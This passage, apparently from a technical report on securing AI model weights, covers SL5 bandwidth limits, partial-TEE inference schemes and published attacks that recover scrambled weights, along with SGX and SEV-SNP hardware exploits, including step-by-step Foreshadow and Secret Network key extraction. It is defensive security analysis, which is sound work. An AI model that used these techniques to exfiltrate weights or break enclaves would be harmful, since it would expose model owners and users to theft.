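| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

These speeds are illustrative, since the draft does not specify a limit. Assuming four bytes per token, the link could still carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second at 1 megabit per second. An attacker who used the whole link would block legitimate traffic, which staff should notice. One who used only a tenth of it to avoid attention would need about two and a half years.

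The limit has to account for every route out. If ten Weight Enclaves each held a copy of the model, an attacker inside all of them could take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in just over nine days. Compressing the weights first would also save time.

A bandwidth limit does not protect the key, because a 256-bit key would pass through the same link in about a quarter of a millisecond. Anyone who had the key could then decrypt any encrypted copy outside the zone. Such copies would exist because the draft requires laboratories to move large amounts of data between Weight Enclaves on encrypted drives. A split key would help, since a thief who stole a drive and bribed one key holder still could not read the drive.

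The approach assumes that a model is much larger than the output its users need, and Thiergart and colleagues say other controls are necessary where this is not true. The assumption might not hold for automated research. If 100,000 AI agents each sent out 50 tokens a second, they would need 160 megabits per second, enough to copy a terabyte in 14 hours. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or sending out only research plans for weaker models to carry out.

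Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group where a model's output is small, but much less so for a laboratory running agents on a large scale.

Bandwidth limits also do little to protect research ideas, which the draft counts among a laboratory's critical assets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They recommend limiting how many people know all the details.

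### What laboratories have promised

Public commitments have been weaker than the draft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, reviewed the second versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks. Nevo wrote that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not include multi-party authorization, which RAND introduces at SL3. Nevo found no commitment to specific security measures in OpenAI's framework, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

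This is one critic's reading of the companies' policies, which may have changed since. It also covers only what the companies promised publicly, and a company may require two people to approve access to weights without saying so.

Security staff from the laboratories have contributed to the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief at Google DeepMind, but state that those listed do not necessarily endorse the document. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories.

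### Open questions and cost

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Two-person control assumes that a spy will rarely be paired with another spy or with someone they can bribe. Companies lack a government's access to records, and the draft says they may need classified contracts or new laws to close the gap. Privacy laws in places such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely they can monitor employees.

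It is also unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance links against a state. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic, but it still forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves. Developers who train a model across several sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout. The draft tentatively proposes carrying updates between sites on drives once a day instead. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible.

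The SL5 draft standard also questions whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, since chip makers have to design in the security features years ahead. It lets a laboratory's own security chief certify the laboratory's buildings, but questions how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation.

Even supporters of SL5 expect it to be expensive and late. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. Nevo argues that companies have too little reason to pay for such security themselves, because others would bear much of the harm from a theft and a company that spent heavily would fall behind its rivals. Nevo recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch.

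The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 project, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a change of course, SL5 will probably not be ready before AI can automate AI research. The task force designed SL5 for that stage.

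## Keeping only part of a model inside the enclave

A company that ships its model inside a phone, a car or a customer's server can't rely on guarded buildings, because the person holding the machine might copy the weights. Many of these machines have an enclave on the main processor but no GPU with a confidential mode like NVIDIA's, which could protect the whole model. Researchers have therefore designed systems that run most of the model on an ordinary GPU and keep only a few layers, or a secret that unscrambles the part on the GPU, in the enclave.

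Running the whole model inside the enclave would be safer but very slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown at up to 50 times. Enclave memory is also limited. Arm's TrustZone, a common enclave in phones, has 16 to 64 megabytes, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). A single matrix in one layer of Llama 3 8B takes up 112 megabytes.

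Splitting a model between an enclave and a GPU is attractive because the enclave needs to do only a small share of the work. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute about 66% of a language model's operations to multiplying inputs by weights and another 25% to multiplications inside the attention mechanism. A GPU does both quickly, and the enclave can handle the rest, such as normalisation.

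None of these designs stops a user from asking the model questions and training a copy on the answers. They aim only to ensure that someone who holds the machine can do no better than that. To test them, researchers build a copy from whatever the GPU exposes plus a few of the model's answers, usually numbering less than 1% of the training examples, and compare it with a copy built without the exposed weights.

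### Whose secret the enclave keeps

A design that works on a user's device can be useless in the cloud, and vice versa, because the secret is different. On a device, the secret is the owner's weights, and the likely thief is the user. In the cloud, the company running the model may already own the weights, and the secret is the user's prompt.

| Design | What the GPU receives | What it protects |
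|---|---|---|
| Shielding chosen layers (DarkneTZ, Serdab) | The remaining layers, unaltered | The owner's weights |
| Scrambling (TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet, TSQP) | Weights in a secret order, rescaled, or both | The owner's weights |
| Both (SOTER) | About 80% of the layers, multiplied by a secret number | The owner's weights |
| Masking inputs (Slalom, SpliTEE) | All the large weight matrices, unaltered, and inputs with added noise | The user's prompts |

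Some systems combine methods from more than one row. For example, TransLinkGuard also masks some inputs to stop an observer from working out the secret order.

### Masking an input

Slalom, a 2019 design by Tramèr and Boneh, hides an input x by adding random numbers r before sending it to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W, and the enclave subtracts the effect of the noise:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

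Suppose the rows of W are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the input x is (3, 4) and the noise r is (5, 2).

1. The enclave sends x + r = (8, 6).
2. The GPU returns W(x + r) = (2×8 + 1×6, 1×8 + 3×6) = (22, 26).
3. The enclave subtracts Wr = (12, 11) and gets (10, 15), which is exactly Wx.

If the enclave works with remainders, as in Shamir's scheme, and draws new noise for each input, (8, 6) is equally consistent with every possible input, so the GPU's operator learns neither x nor Wx. But if the enclave uses the same noise for two inputs, the operator can subtract one masked input from the other to get the difference between the original inputs.

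The mask doesn't protect W, which the GPU needs to multiply. It also works only for linear steps, where the effect of the noise can be subtracted afterwards. The enclave must do the other steps itself, so data passes back and forth at every layer. Calculating Wr also takes as much work as calculating Wx. Slalom calculates Wr in advance, but each new mask still needs its own multiplication, and designers later made a serious mistake trying to avoid this work.

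### Scrambling the weights

To protect the weights themselves, the owner can rescale and reorder the rows of W before giving it to the GPU. With the same W, the owner could multiply the first row by 3 and the second by 5, then swap them to get the rows (5, 15) and (6, 3). For the input (3, 4), the GPU returns (75, 30). The enclave swaps the numbers back, divides by 3 and 5, and recovers (10, 15).

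This takes the enclave little computation. A matrix with 768 rows has 768! possible orders, far too many to try one by one, but an attacker often doesn't have to guess the order.

### How public models undo the shielding

Companies often take a public model and train it further on private data (fine-tuning), which leaves most of the weights close to their public values. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the public model. The attacker copied the exposed layers, used public weights for the hidden parts, and trained the result on a small number of the protected model's answers. The table shows the copy's accuracy when the protected model is ResNet18, an image classifier, tested on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of image. The last column averages results across twelve combinations of model and test, scaled so that complete shielding equals 1.

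| What the enclave shielded | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear layers, with the others scrambled (ShadowNet) | 91.6% | 4.28 |
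| Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |

On average, ShadowNet did no better than leaving the model open. The exposed parts also helped the attacker tell whether a particular image was in the private training data.

Shielding more layers helps, but there was no reliable way to know how many were enough. For AlexNet, another image classifier, matching the safety of complete shielding required putting all of the computation in the enclave for two tests but only 39% for the other two. An owner would have to run the attack on each model to find out how much to shield. *SecureInfer* (2025) argues that rules for picking layers suit language models even less, because these models spread information across layers, attention heads and token positions.

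Zhang and colleagues blame the order of work. Owners train the whole model on private data and only then decide what to hide, by which time every layer contains something private. Their alternative, TEESlice, leaves the public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the enclave. Copies of a TEESlice model scored 1.23 on the relative scale, and the enclave did less than a tenth of the work that earlier designs needed for comparable safety. The protected models lost no accuracy, but the owner has to train the model this way from the start. A later section covers separately trained modules in more detail.

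In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar arrangement but try to reduce traffic between the enclave and GPU by shielding only the most sensitive private additions. This brings back the problem of deciding which private weights are safe to expose.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

*Game of Arrows* attacks scrambled language models with ArrowMatch, which treats each row or column of weights as a vector. Reordering or stretching the vectors doesn't change their directions.

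In the small example, the GPU holds (5, 15) and (6, 3). Suppose the public model has a row (2.1, 0.9). Its cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is 0.998 with (6, 3) and 0.66 with (5, 15), so the attacker knows that (6, 3) came from this row. Real models are even easier to match because their vectors have hundreds of dimensions. On average, the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between a fine-tuned vector and its public original was 0.0006, while the next-nearest public vector was 0.80 away. Once the attacker knows the order, they estimate the lengths from the public model and correct them with a little training.

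Wang and colleagues tested the ArrowMatch attack on five scrambling schemes, using versions of BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT. It recovered over 99% of the order. The stolen copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made against a fully shielded model, compared with 1.70 times for copies of an unprotected model. The largest model was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The copy of its TransLinkGuard version scored 94.95% on a sentiment test, the same as the unprotected model. TSQP trains its weights to differ from the public ones, but too much difference makes the model worse, and copies made by attacking TSQP were still 1.64 times as accurate as those made against a fully shielded model.

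Their repair, ArrowCloak, turns the arrows. It adds a different multiple of one secret arrow v to each weight arrow w_i before shuffling:

new w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v

The p_i and q_i are secret numbers. The enclave needs only one extra product of the input with v to undo the change. ArrowMatch's score fell to 1.10. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input on a desktop computer with an SGX enclave and an ordinary GPU. It took 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the enclave and 4.3 seconds with Slalom, which does not hide the weights.

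Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography relies.

### Breaking the repair

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) says that argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, a designer must prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. *Game of Arrows* instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to resemble LWE, which doesn't show how hard they are to solve. The conversion to whole numbers also left one side of the equation too large by a constant factor.

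The scheme's security proof was flawed, and the scheme itself was also breakable. Every mask is a multiple of the same vector, so the scrambled vectors vary most along that vector's direction, which the attacker can find with a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. The attacker then removes that direction from both the scrambled and the public weights. If the vectors have 768 dimensions, 767 remain, which is plenty for matching them as before.

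This attack, ArrowRevelio, needs no answers from the protected model. It recovered 99.92 to 100% of the order across six combinations of model and task. On the classification tasks, the rebuilt models gave the same answer as the originals 94 to 99.5% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then tried masks with more secret directions on a BERT model. The copy agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs with 64 directions and on 48% with 512, which is about what guessing would give on a test with two possible answers. Enough directions therefore spoil the copy, even though the attack still found 99.98% of the order. But for a 768 by 768 matrix, undoing 512 directions takes the enclave about 786,000 multiplications per token, while computing the whole layer itself would take 590,000, so there is no reason to use the GPU.

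*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had also proposed masks built from a small number of directions. It reported a relative theft score of 0.94 and an average delay 1.49 times normal, compared with 112 times normal when everything runs in the enclave.

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that LoRO, ArrowCloak, TSQP and four other schemes all scramble weights in ways that fit one formula:

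scrambled W = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few scattered entries, L adds a low-rank mask, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. Any efficient combination of the four also has this form, so a designer gains little by combining existing methods. The Collapse attack targets the general formula.

Collapse exploits the regular mask changes that several designs use to stop an observer from building up information about any one mask. The weights underneath stay the same, so an attacker with four differently masked copies can work out which part changed and subtract it. The attacker then uses the public model to recover the order, and corrects the scale by training on a few answers. Zhou and colleagues counted a theft as successful if the copy came within five percentage points of the original's accuracy. They tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

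They also propose a repair that mixes rows and columns together instead of only moving and stretching them. On average, it reduced the copies to the quality an attacker could get without the exposed weights. But they tested it only against Collapse in its existing form, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. The result is weak evidence of security, because ArrowCloak also did well against the one attack its designers had in mind.

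Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* (2026) that model owners still have to choose between schemes with real security guarantees, which are slow because they call the enclave so often, and faster schemes that are insecure. SLIM is their attempt to provide both security and speed.

A split key would not have stopped these attacks, because the attacker is an approved user who reads the scrambled weights from the GPU while the model runs and never needs the key.

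### Noise from a short list

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all need the public model that the owner started from, which doesn't exist for a frontier model trained from scratch. The attack by Saini and colleagues doesn't need a public model, because it exploits a flaw in how the enclave generates its noise.

They studied a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, in which the enclave adds noise to an input, shuffles it and sends it to the GPU. The enclave must later subtract the effect of the noise, the Wr of the earlier example. With fresh noise each time, this took 70 milliseconds per layer for Llama 3 8B, and a user waited 187 seconds for the first token of an answer. To reduce the delay, a designer might prepare a few noise vectors in advance, store their effects, and mix them in random proportions for each input. With ten stored vectors, the delay per layer fell to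 0.23 milliseconds and the wait to 3.6 seconds.

The mixtures look random but are not random enough. Take the extreme case of a single stored vector, (5, 2), which the enclave multiplies by 1, 2 or 3 before adding it to the input (3, 4):

| Noise | Masked input | 2 × first number − 5 × second |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (8, 6) | −14 |
| (10, 4) | (13, 8) | −14 |
| (15, 6) | (18, 10) | −14 |

In the last column, the noise cancels whatever the multiplier, leaving −14, the same value the unmasked input gives. Ten stored vectors can hide only ten dimensions this way. This input has 14,336 dimensions, so the other 14,326 are unprotected.

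To learn which ten dimensions the noise occupies, an attacker first feeds the enclave a vector of zeros about a dozen times, so that the output is pure noise. The attacker then feeds in a vector with a single 1 in the first position, filters out the noise and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for every position reveals the secret order. This took about 6 minutes for one layer of Llama 3 8B and about 101 minutes for one layer of a 405-billion-parameter model. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave.

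The attacker must be able to choose what enters the enclave. Most of these designs assume a weaker attacker, though a device's owner would often have this power. Saini and colleagues also ran the attack on a simulation. They argue that the speed figures would lead any designer of such a system to take the shortcut, but a version with fresh noise would not have this flaw.

SOTER does use ten stored vectors, but it uses them to check that the GPU is computing correctly. It mixes test inputs with known answers among the real inputs. An attacker can use the same mathematics to identify the tests, answer them correctly, and tamper with everything else.

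Mixing a random selection of the stored vectors only increased the number of samples the attacker needed. Storing more vectors slowed the attack proportionally, but a 128-megabyte enclave can hold at most about 56 per layer. The remedy is to use fresh noise, but this made the system 37 to 55 times slower.

### Protecting prompts with SpliTEE

Masking is more reliable when the secret is the user's prompt, because the design doesn't have to hide the weights from the GPU. But Slalom's masks require whole-number arithmetic, and rounding a model's values to fit makes its answers less accurate.

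*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's usual decimal arithmetic and adds noise according to differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn. Any noised value the GPU receives must be nearly as likely under one input as under another. A parameter, ε, sets how close the two likelihoods must be, and a smaller ε means more noise. The amount of noise also depends on how far apart two inputs to the same step can be, so much of the paper works out that distance for each step of a language model.

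Too much noise damages the answer even though the enclave later subtracts it, because computers store decimals to a limited number of digits. In a common 32-bit format, adding a million to 1.2346 and then subtracting it leaves 1.25. Batan Arachchige and colleagues calculate how large this error can get and choose ε to keep it too small to affect the model's answers. The resulting guarantee is weaker than Slalom's, since differential privacy limits the leak without eliminating it.

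To test whether the limit was good enough, they trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the data sent to the GPU. Without noise, it recovered almost 80% of the prompt. With noise, it did no better than guessing the common tokens that unrelated prompts share, even when they trained it on noised data.

SpliTEE ran Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an ordinary GPU. It was nearly twice as fast as running everything in the virtual machine, up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models, and more accurate than Slalom. Its threat model covers only an operator who looks at the data but runs the computation correctly. Its speed is modest compared with that of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so it makes most sense for a provider whose GPUs have no confidential mode.

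## Intel SGX: Foreshadow and the Secret Network master key

Keeping part of a model in an enclave protects it only if nobody can read the enclave's contents. Several flaws in Intel's processors have made those contents readable. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, could read an SGX enclave even if the enclave's code had no bugs. In 2022, researchers used a different flaw to extract the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that kept a copy of the key in every participant's enclave.

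### Speculative execution

A processor can carry out many instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from memory. To avoid waiting, it runs the likely next instructions early, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data those instructions fetched stays in the cache. An attacker can detect it there because cached data loads faster.

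Meltdown, one of the first attacks of this kind, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. The processor rejected the forbidden read, but only after later instructions had used the value and left a trace of it in the cache.

Meltdown failed against SGX. When a program outside an enclave tries to read the enclave's memory, the processor returns a dummy value, 0xFF, instead of raising an error, so the speculative instructions get only that value.

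### How Foreshadow read an enclave

Two teams independently found a way around the dummy value and reported it to Intel in January 2018. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, describe how the attack reads one byte:

1. The attacker sets up an array with 256 slots, one for each value a byte can have, and clears it from the cache.
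2. The attacker gets the secret into the first-level (L1) cache, the fastest cache on a processor core, where data is unencrypted.
3. The attacker marks the enclave's page as absent in the page table, the list that translates a program's addresses into physical ones.
4. The attacker tries to read the byte. The processor notices that the page is absent before it reaches the SGX check that would supply the dummy value. While it prepares to raise an error, it looks up the page's physical address in the L1 cache anyway and passes the real byte to the next instructions.
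5. Those instructions read the slot with the same number as the byte. If the byte is 83, they read slot 83.
6. The processor raises the error and discards the results, but slot 83 is now in the cache. The attacker times all 256 slots and finds that slot 83 loads fastest.

SGX made the second step easy. Enclave memory was small, so SGX let the operating system move encrypted pages out to ordinary memory and back. The instruction that brings a page back decrypts it and leaves the whole page in the L1 cache. An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore read an enclave's entire memory without running the enclave. The integrity tree in early SGX did not prevent this, because it protects data outside the chip.

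### Consequences of a stolen attestation key

The researchers also used Foreshadow on Intel's quoting enclave, which signs attestation reports. The enclave stores the machine's attestation key on disk, encrypted with a sealing key that the chip derives for that enclave. They read the sealing key, decrypted the attestation key and signed reports for enclaves that did not exist. Intel's verification service accepted the reports.

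| What the attacker steals | What they can do with it |
|---|---|
| The contents of one enclave | Read the secrets it holds |
| An enclave's sealing key | Read its stored files, or change them without the enclave noticing |
| A machine's attestation key | Pass off any program on any computer as a genuine enclave |

The attestation key is the most serious loss because it exposes people who never used the compromised machine. For example, an attacker could use it to forge a report and get a model's key from a developer's key broker.

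SGX's privacy protection made the problem worse. SGX used a group signature scheme called EPID, which shows that a genuine Intel chip signed a report without revealing which chip. An attacker could therefore use a single stolen key to sign reports for any number of fake enclaves, and customers could not tell them from real ones until Intel revoked the key.

Revocation also had limits, because each revoked key made attestation take longer. In the 2022 version of their paper on SGX failures, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues calculated that publishing about 720,000 stolen keys from one group would make each attestation in that group take about an hour. They estimated that such an attack would cost $36 million.

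### Intel's repairs

Intel disclosed the flaw on 14 August 2018 in its *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update*. It repaired SGX by updating the microcode, the instructions that control how a processor works internally, so that processors clear the L1 cache when they leave an enclave.

Clearing the cache on exit is not enough when hyperthreading is on, because two programs can then run on one core at the same time and share its L1 cache. Intel therefore added hyperthreading status to attestation reports, so that customers could refuse machines that had it on. Intel warns in *L1 Terminal Fault* that turning hyperthreading off does not fix the flaw by itself.

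The update also raised the security version number of SGX and gave each machine new sealing and attestation keys. Intel calls this process trusted computing base recovery. Once customers require the new version, keys stolen from the old one no longer work.

Foreshadow is mostly no longer a threat, since Intel's later processors do not have the flaw, but the same kind of theft has happened again. *SGAxe* describes how researchers used a later attack, CacheOut, to steal SGX attestation keys and pass off fake enclaves as genuine. Intel numbers its recoveries and had reached number 19 by May 2025.

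### ÆPIC Leak

The flaw that exposed Secret Network involved the APIC, the interrupt controller in each processor core, rather than speculative execution. Software can read the APIC's settings at a range of memory addresses. Each setting takes up 4 bytes of a 16-byte slot, and Intel's manual leaves the other 12 bytes undefined.

*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) reported that reading those 12 bytes on Intel's Ice Lake and Alder Lake chips returned old data from a buffer between two levels of cache. Some of it was unencrypted enclave data, which the attacker could read directly instead of inferring it from timings.

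To choose what appeared in the buffer, the researchers repeatedly moved an enclave's pages out of protected memory and back. They read 335 bytes per second with an error rate of about 8%. They could read only 37.5% of each page, but SGX saves an enclave's registers to memory whenever the host interrupts it, and encryption keys pass through those registers. Recovering an AES key took 1.35 seconds on average and succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts. They also extracted a machine's attestation key.

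The attack requires control of the host, so a cloud customer could not use it against other customers. But Borrello and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one up-to-date machine to extract an enclave's secrets or an attestation key. They add that the attack might endanger TDX, which relies on SGX for attestation.

### One key in every enclave

Secret Network is a blockchain that encrypts transactions, which anyone can read on most blockchains. SGX enclaves decrypt the transactions to run smart contracts, the programs that control assets on the blockchain. The network launched its smart contracts in September 2020, and its currency was worth about $150 million in total by October 2022.

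All of Secret Network's encryption depended on a 32-byte secret called the consensus seed. Every node (participating computer) derived keys from it, including one to read users' messages and another to read stored data such as account balances. The seed had not changed since the network launched.

To join, a new node published an attestation report and a public key. Existing nodes checked the report, encrypted the seed with the public key and published the result, which only the new node's enclave could decrypt. To propose blocks of transactions, a node had to be among the top 80 by deposit, which required at least $35,100. A node that only read the network needed no deposit. The project chose this so that services such as transaction search sites could run their own nodes.

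In *SoK*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues took advantage of this open registration. The community believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect the network, because the project's documentation required a server feature that none of the chips in the original ÆPIC Leak paper had. The researchers bought an ordinary Hewlett Packard Enterprise server with a newer chip, an Intel Xeon E-2334, which had both the feature and the flaw. The server passed attestation, and the network sent its enclave the seed.

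The enclave stored the seed on disk, encrypted with AES. The researchers stopped it just after it had loaded the AES key and used ÆPIC Leak to read parts of the key material. AES expands its key into a series of round keys, each made up of four words, and the leak missed the first word of each. The missing word can be calculated from two others:

first word of the next round key = second word of the next round key ⊕ second word of the current one

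The researchers could work backwards from one complete round key to the original key. They did not know which of the ten round keys they had, so they tried all ten. Only the correct original key passed the file's built-in check for tampering.

### What the seed exposed

With the seed, an attacker could read every private transaction since the network began, along with all balances and contract data. The encrypted records were public and permanent, so anyone could have copied them years earlier. The attacker could also read new transactions as long as the network kept the same seed.

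The seed did not let an attacker create or steal currency, because the nodes agree on transactions without relying on enclaves. Some assets were still at risk, such as digital collectibles that contained secret login keys. An attacker could also have profited from seeing other people's trades before they went through.

The researchers decrypted only their own transactions, including a collectible with a hidden image they had made for the test. To prove they had obtained the seed, they signed a message with a key derived from it. They then deleted the main network's keys.

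The researchers do not know whether anyone else had stolen the seed before them. According to their website, SGX.Fail (*How Stuff Gets eXposed*), an attacker only had to register a vulnerable machine in time and could then extract the seed years later without contacting the network. Even an operator who was honest when joining with a vulnerable machine could later decide to extract the seed.

Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before they closed registration were potentially vulnerable. The true share could be higher, because a node's operator could use it to pass the seed to a vulnerable machine without leaving a record on the blockchain.

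### Why the vulnerable server passed attestation

ÆPIC Leak had been public for almost two months when the researchers confirmed that it worked on Secret Network. Intel still treated vulnerable machines as trusted.

| Date | Event | Days since the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | ÆPIC Leak becomes public | 0 |
| 1 October 2022 | Researchers confirm the attack and contact Secret Network | 53 |
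| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops registering nodes | 56 |
| 2 November 2022 | Registration reopens for chips without the flaw | 85 |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's recovery date for some machines | 112 |
| January 2023 | Intel's recovery date for popular servers and desktops | At least 145 |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original deadline | 210 |

Intel had scheduled the recovery for March and moved it earlier only after the researchers contacted it. It had chosen the later date to give owners time to update, which is slow for SGX. A processor derives its SGX keys before the operating system starts, so microcode that the operating system loads later cannot change the version in an attestation report. The update has to come in the machine's firmware (BIOS), which each manufacturer tests for each product and owners usually have to install themselves.

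Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delay by examining about 173,000 microcode updates from six manufacturers. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to offer a fix for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix. Owners then needed more time to install the fix.

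If Intel had rejected unpatched machines immediately, many honest users would have lost access to their enclaves. Intel waited to require the patch, so in the meantime unpatched machines still passed attestation and attackers could exploit the published flaw on them.

The customer could not easily apply a stricter rule. Each report contained a group number that identified the chip type and microcode version, but Intel did not publish what the numbers meant. Secret Network needed help from Intel and the researchers to work out which groups to block.

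CyberLink faced the same choice with PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. The company accepted machines even after Intel had marked them as out of date, presumably because few people would update their firmware to watch a film. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow to steal the attestation key from an old, unpatched machine. They then ran CyberLink's software outside SGX with a forged report, and CyberLink's server sent them the keys for playing discs, which they used to play a disc on a computer with no SGX support.

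Intel has since introduced a way for operating systems to update the SGX version number on machines that use DCAP, a newer attestation system. This removes the wait for new firmware, but owners must still install the update and customers must insist on it.

### How Secret Network responded

Three days after the researchers contacted them, the developers closed registration by revoking their own access key for Intel's attestation service, so no new node could get a valid report. They later reopened registration in stages, starting with chip types without the flaw.

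Replacing the seed took longer because the original design made this difficult. The project moved the network to a new, randomly generated seed, and node operators deleted the old one. This protects later transactions from anyone who stole only the old seed. Nothing can restore the privacy of earlier transactions, and van Schaik and colleagues say users should assume those are compromised.

Their account does not mention splitting the new seed among the nodes. If each enclave still receives the whole seed, stealing it from one enclave would again expose everything encrypted under it. Researchers attacked SGX networks again in 2025 with WireTap, which the section on memory-bus devices covers.

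### What a threshold would have changed

Secret Network had, in effect, a 1-of-n arrangement. Extra copies of the seed made the network less likely to lose it but gave thieves more places to find it. If each node had, say, an independent 1% chance of leaking the seed, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, with 10 nodes and 63% with 100.

The real situation was worse, because an attacker could buy and register the most vulnerable machine the network accepted. SGX.Fail says suitable PCs were cheap and widely available.

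With a threshold scheme, the researchers' server would have received only one share of the key. But if registration had stayed free and open, an attacker could have registered enough servers to reach the threshold. To prevent this, the network would have had to give shares only to nodes that were expensive or difficult to set up. For example, it could have divided the key among the 80 block proposers and required shares from 54 of them to use it. At 2022 prices, an attacker running 54 proposers would have needed deposits of at least $1.9 million.

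A threshold would still have helped even if every holder used the same flawed chip. ÆPIC Leak requires control of the host, so one dishonest operator could extract only their own share. An attacker would have had to own 54 machines, break into them or bribe their operators. But the enclaves would have added almost no protection against 54 operators who agreed to cheat. Using different makes of chip, as Signal did in SVR3, would keep one flaw from exposing every share.

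A stolen attestation key is more dangerous to a threshold scheme. Van Schaik and colleagues believe an attacker with such a key could run a complete Secret Network node outside SGX. If the network gave a share to anyone with a valid report, the attacker could pretend to be 54 nodes on a single computer, and EPID would hide that all the reports came from one chip. Holders therefore need some other proof of identity, such as a deposit or a contract with a known organisation.

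A threshold scheme would not hide data that an enclave is already using, whether transactions or a model's weights. Secret Network's nodes all run the same contracts, so each enclave needs the decrypted transactions even if it never holds the whole key. An attacker exploiting a flawed node could copy them as they arrived, but could not decrypt the rest of the network's history with that node alone. The other key holders could stop helping the node once they discovered the flaw.

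Van Schaik and colleagues recommend simpler precautions, such as using several separate keys instead of one master key and admitting new machines by invitation. Separate keys would limit how much of a blockchain's data one theft exposes. They would help less with an AI model that runs on many servers, because every server's copy decrypts to the same weights.

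## AMD SEV-SNP: attacks by the server's own software

Secret Network lost its master key because a machine's owner could read the contents of its enclave. AMD built SEV-SNP to stop this kind of attacker, who controls the host, from reading or changing a whole virtual machine. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least seven attacks that let the host read or change a protected virtual machine without tampering with the memory modules or the processor.

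A bank that runs a developer's model on its own servers has this control, as do a cloud company and a hacker who takes over the company's hypervisor. Two of the attacks, Fabricked and Mior, also require a modified BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

### The Secure Processor and its records

AMD's Secure Processor, which researchers usually call the Platform Security Processor or PSP, runs firmware signed by AMD and starts before the main cores. Only the Secure Processor can create a CVM or sign an attestation report, so the hypervisor must send it a request for either. Most of the attacks end by corrupting one of two records that the Secure Processor keeps in ordinary memory.

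The Reverse Map Table records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page. The main cores check it before they write to a page. The IOMMU, the unit that controls devices' access to memory, checks it when a graphics card or network card tries to reach a page. Some of the table's entries cover the pages that hold the table itself and stop the hypervisor from editing them.

Each CVM also has a guest context page, which holds its measurement and its policy. Among other things, the policy sets whether the host may use debug commands to read and change the CVM's memory. The Secure Processor encrypts this page but does not check whether anyone has altered it. Only the Reverse Map Table keeps the hypervisor from overwriting it.

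The table cannot protect itself until the Secure Processor has filled it in. *RMPocalypse*, an attack from October 2025, exploited a gap in the temporary protections used until then. Overwriting 8 bytes was enough to compromise the whole table. AMD tracks the flaw as CVE-2025-0033, with a severity score of 6.0 out of 10, according to SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse*.

### An interconnect that the host configures

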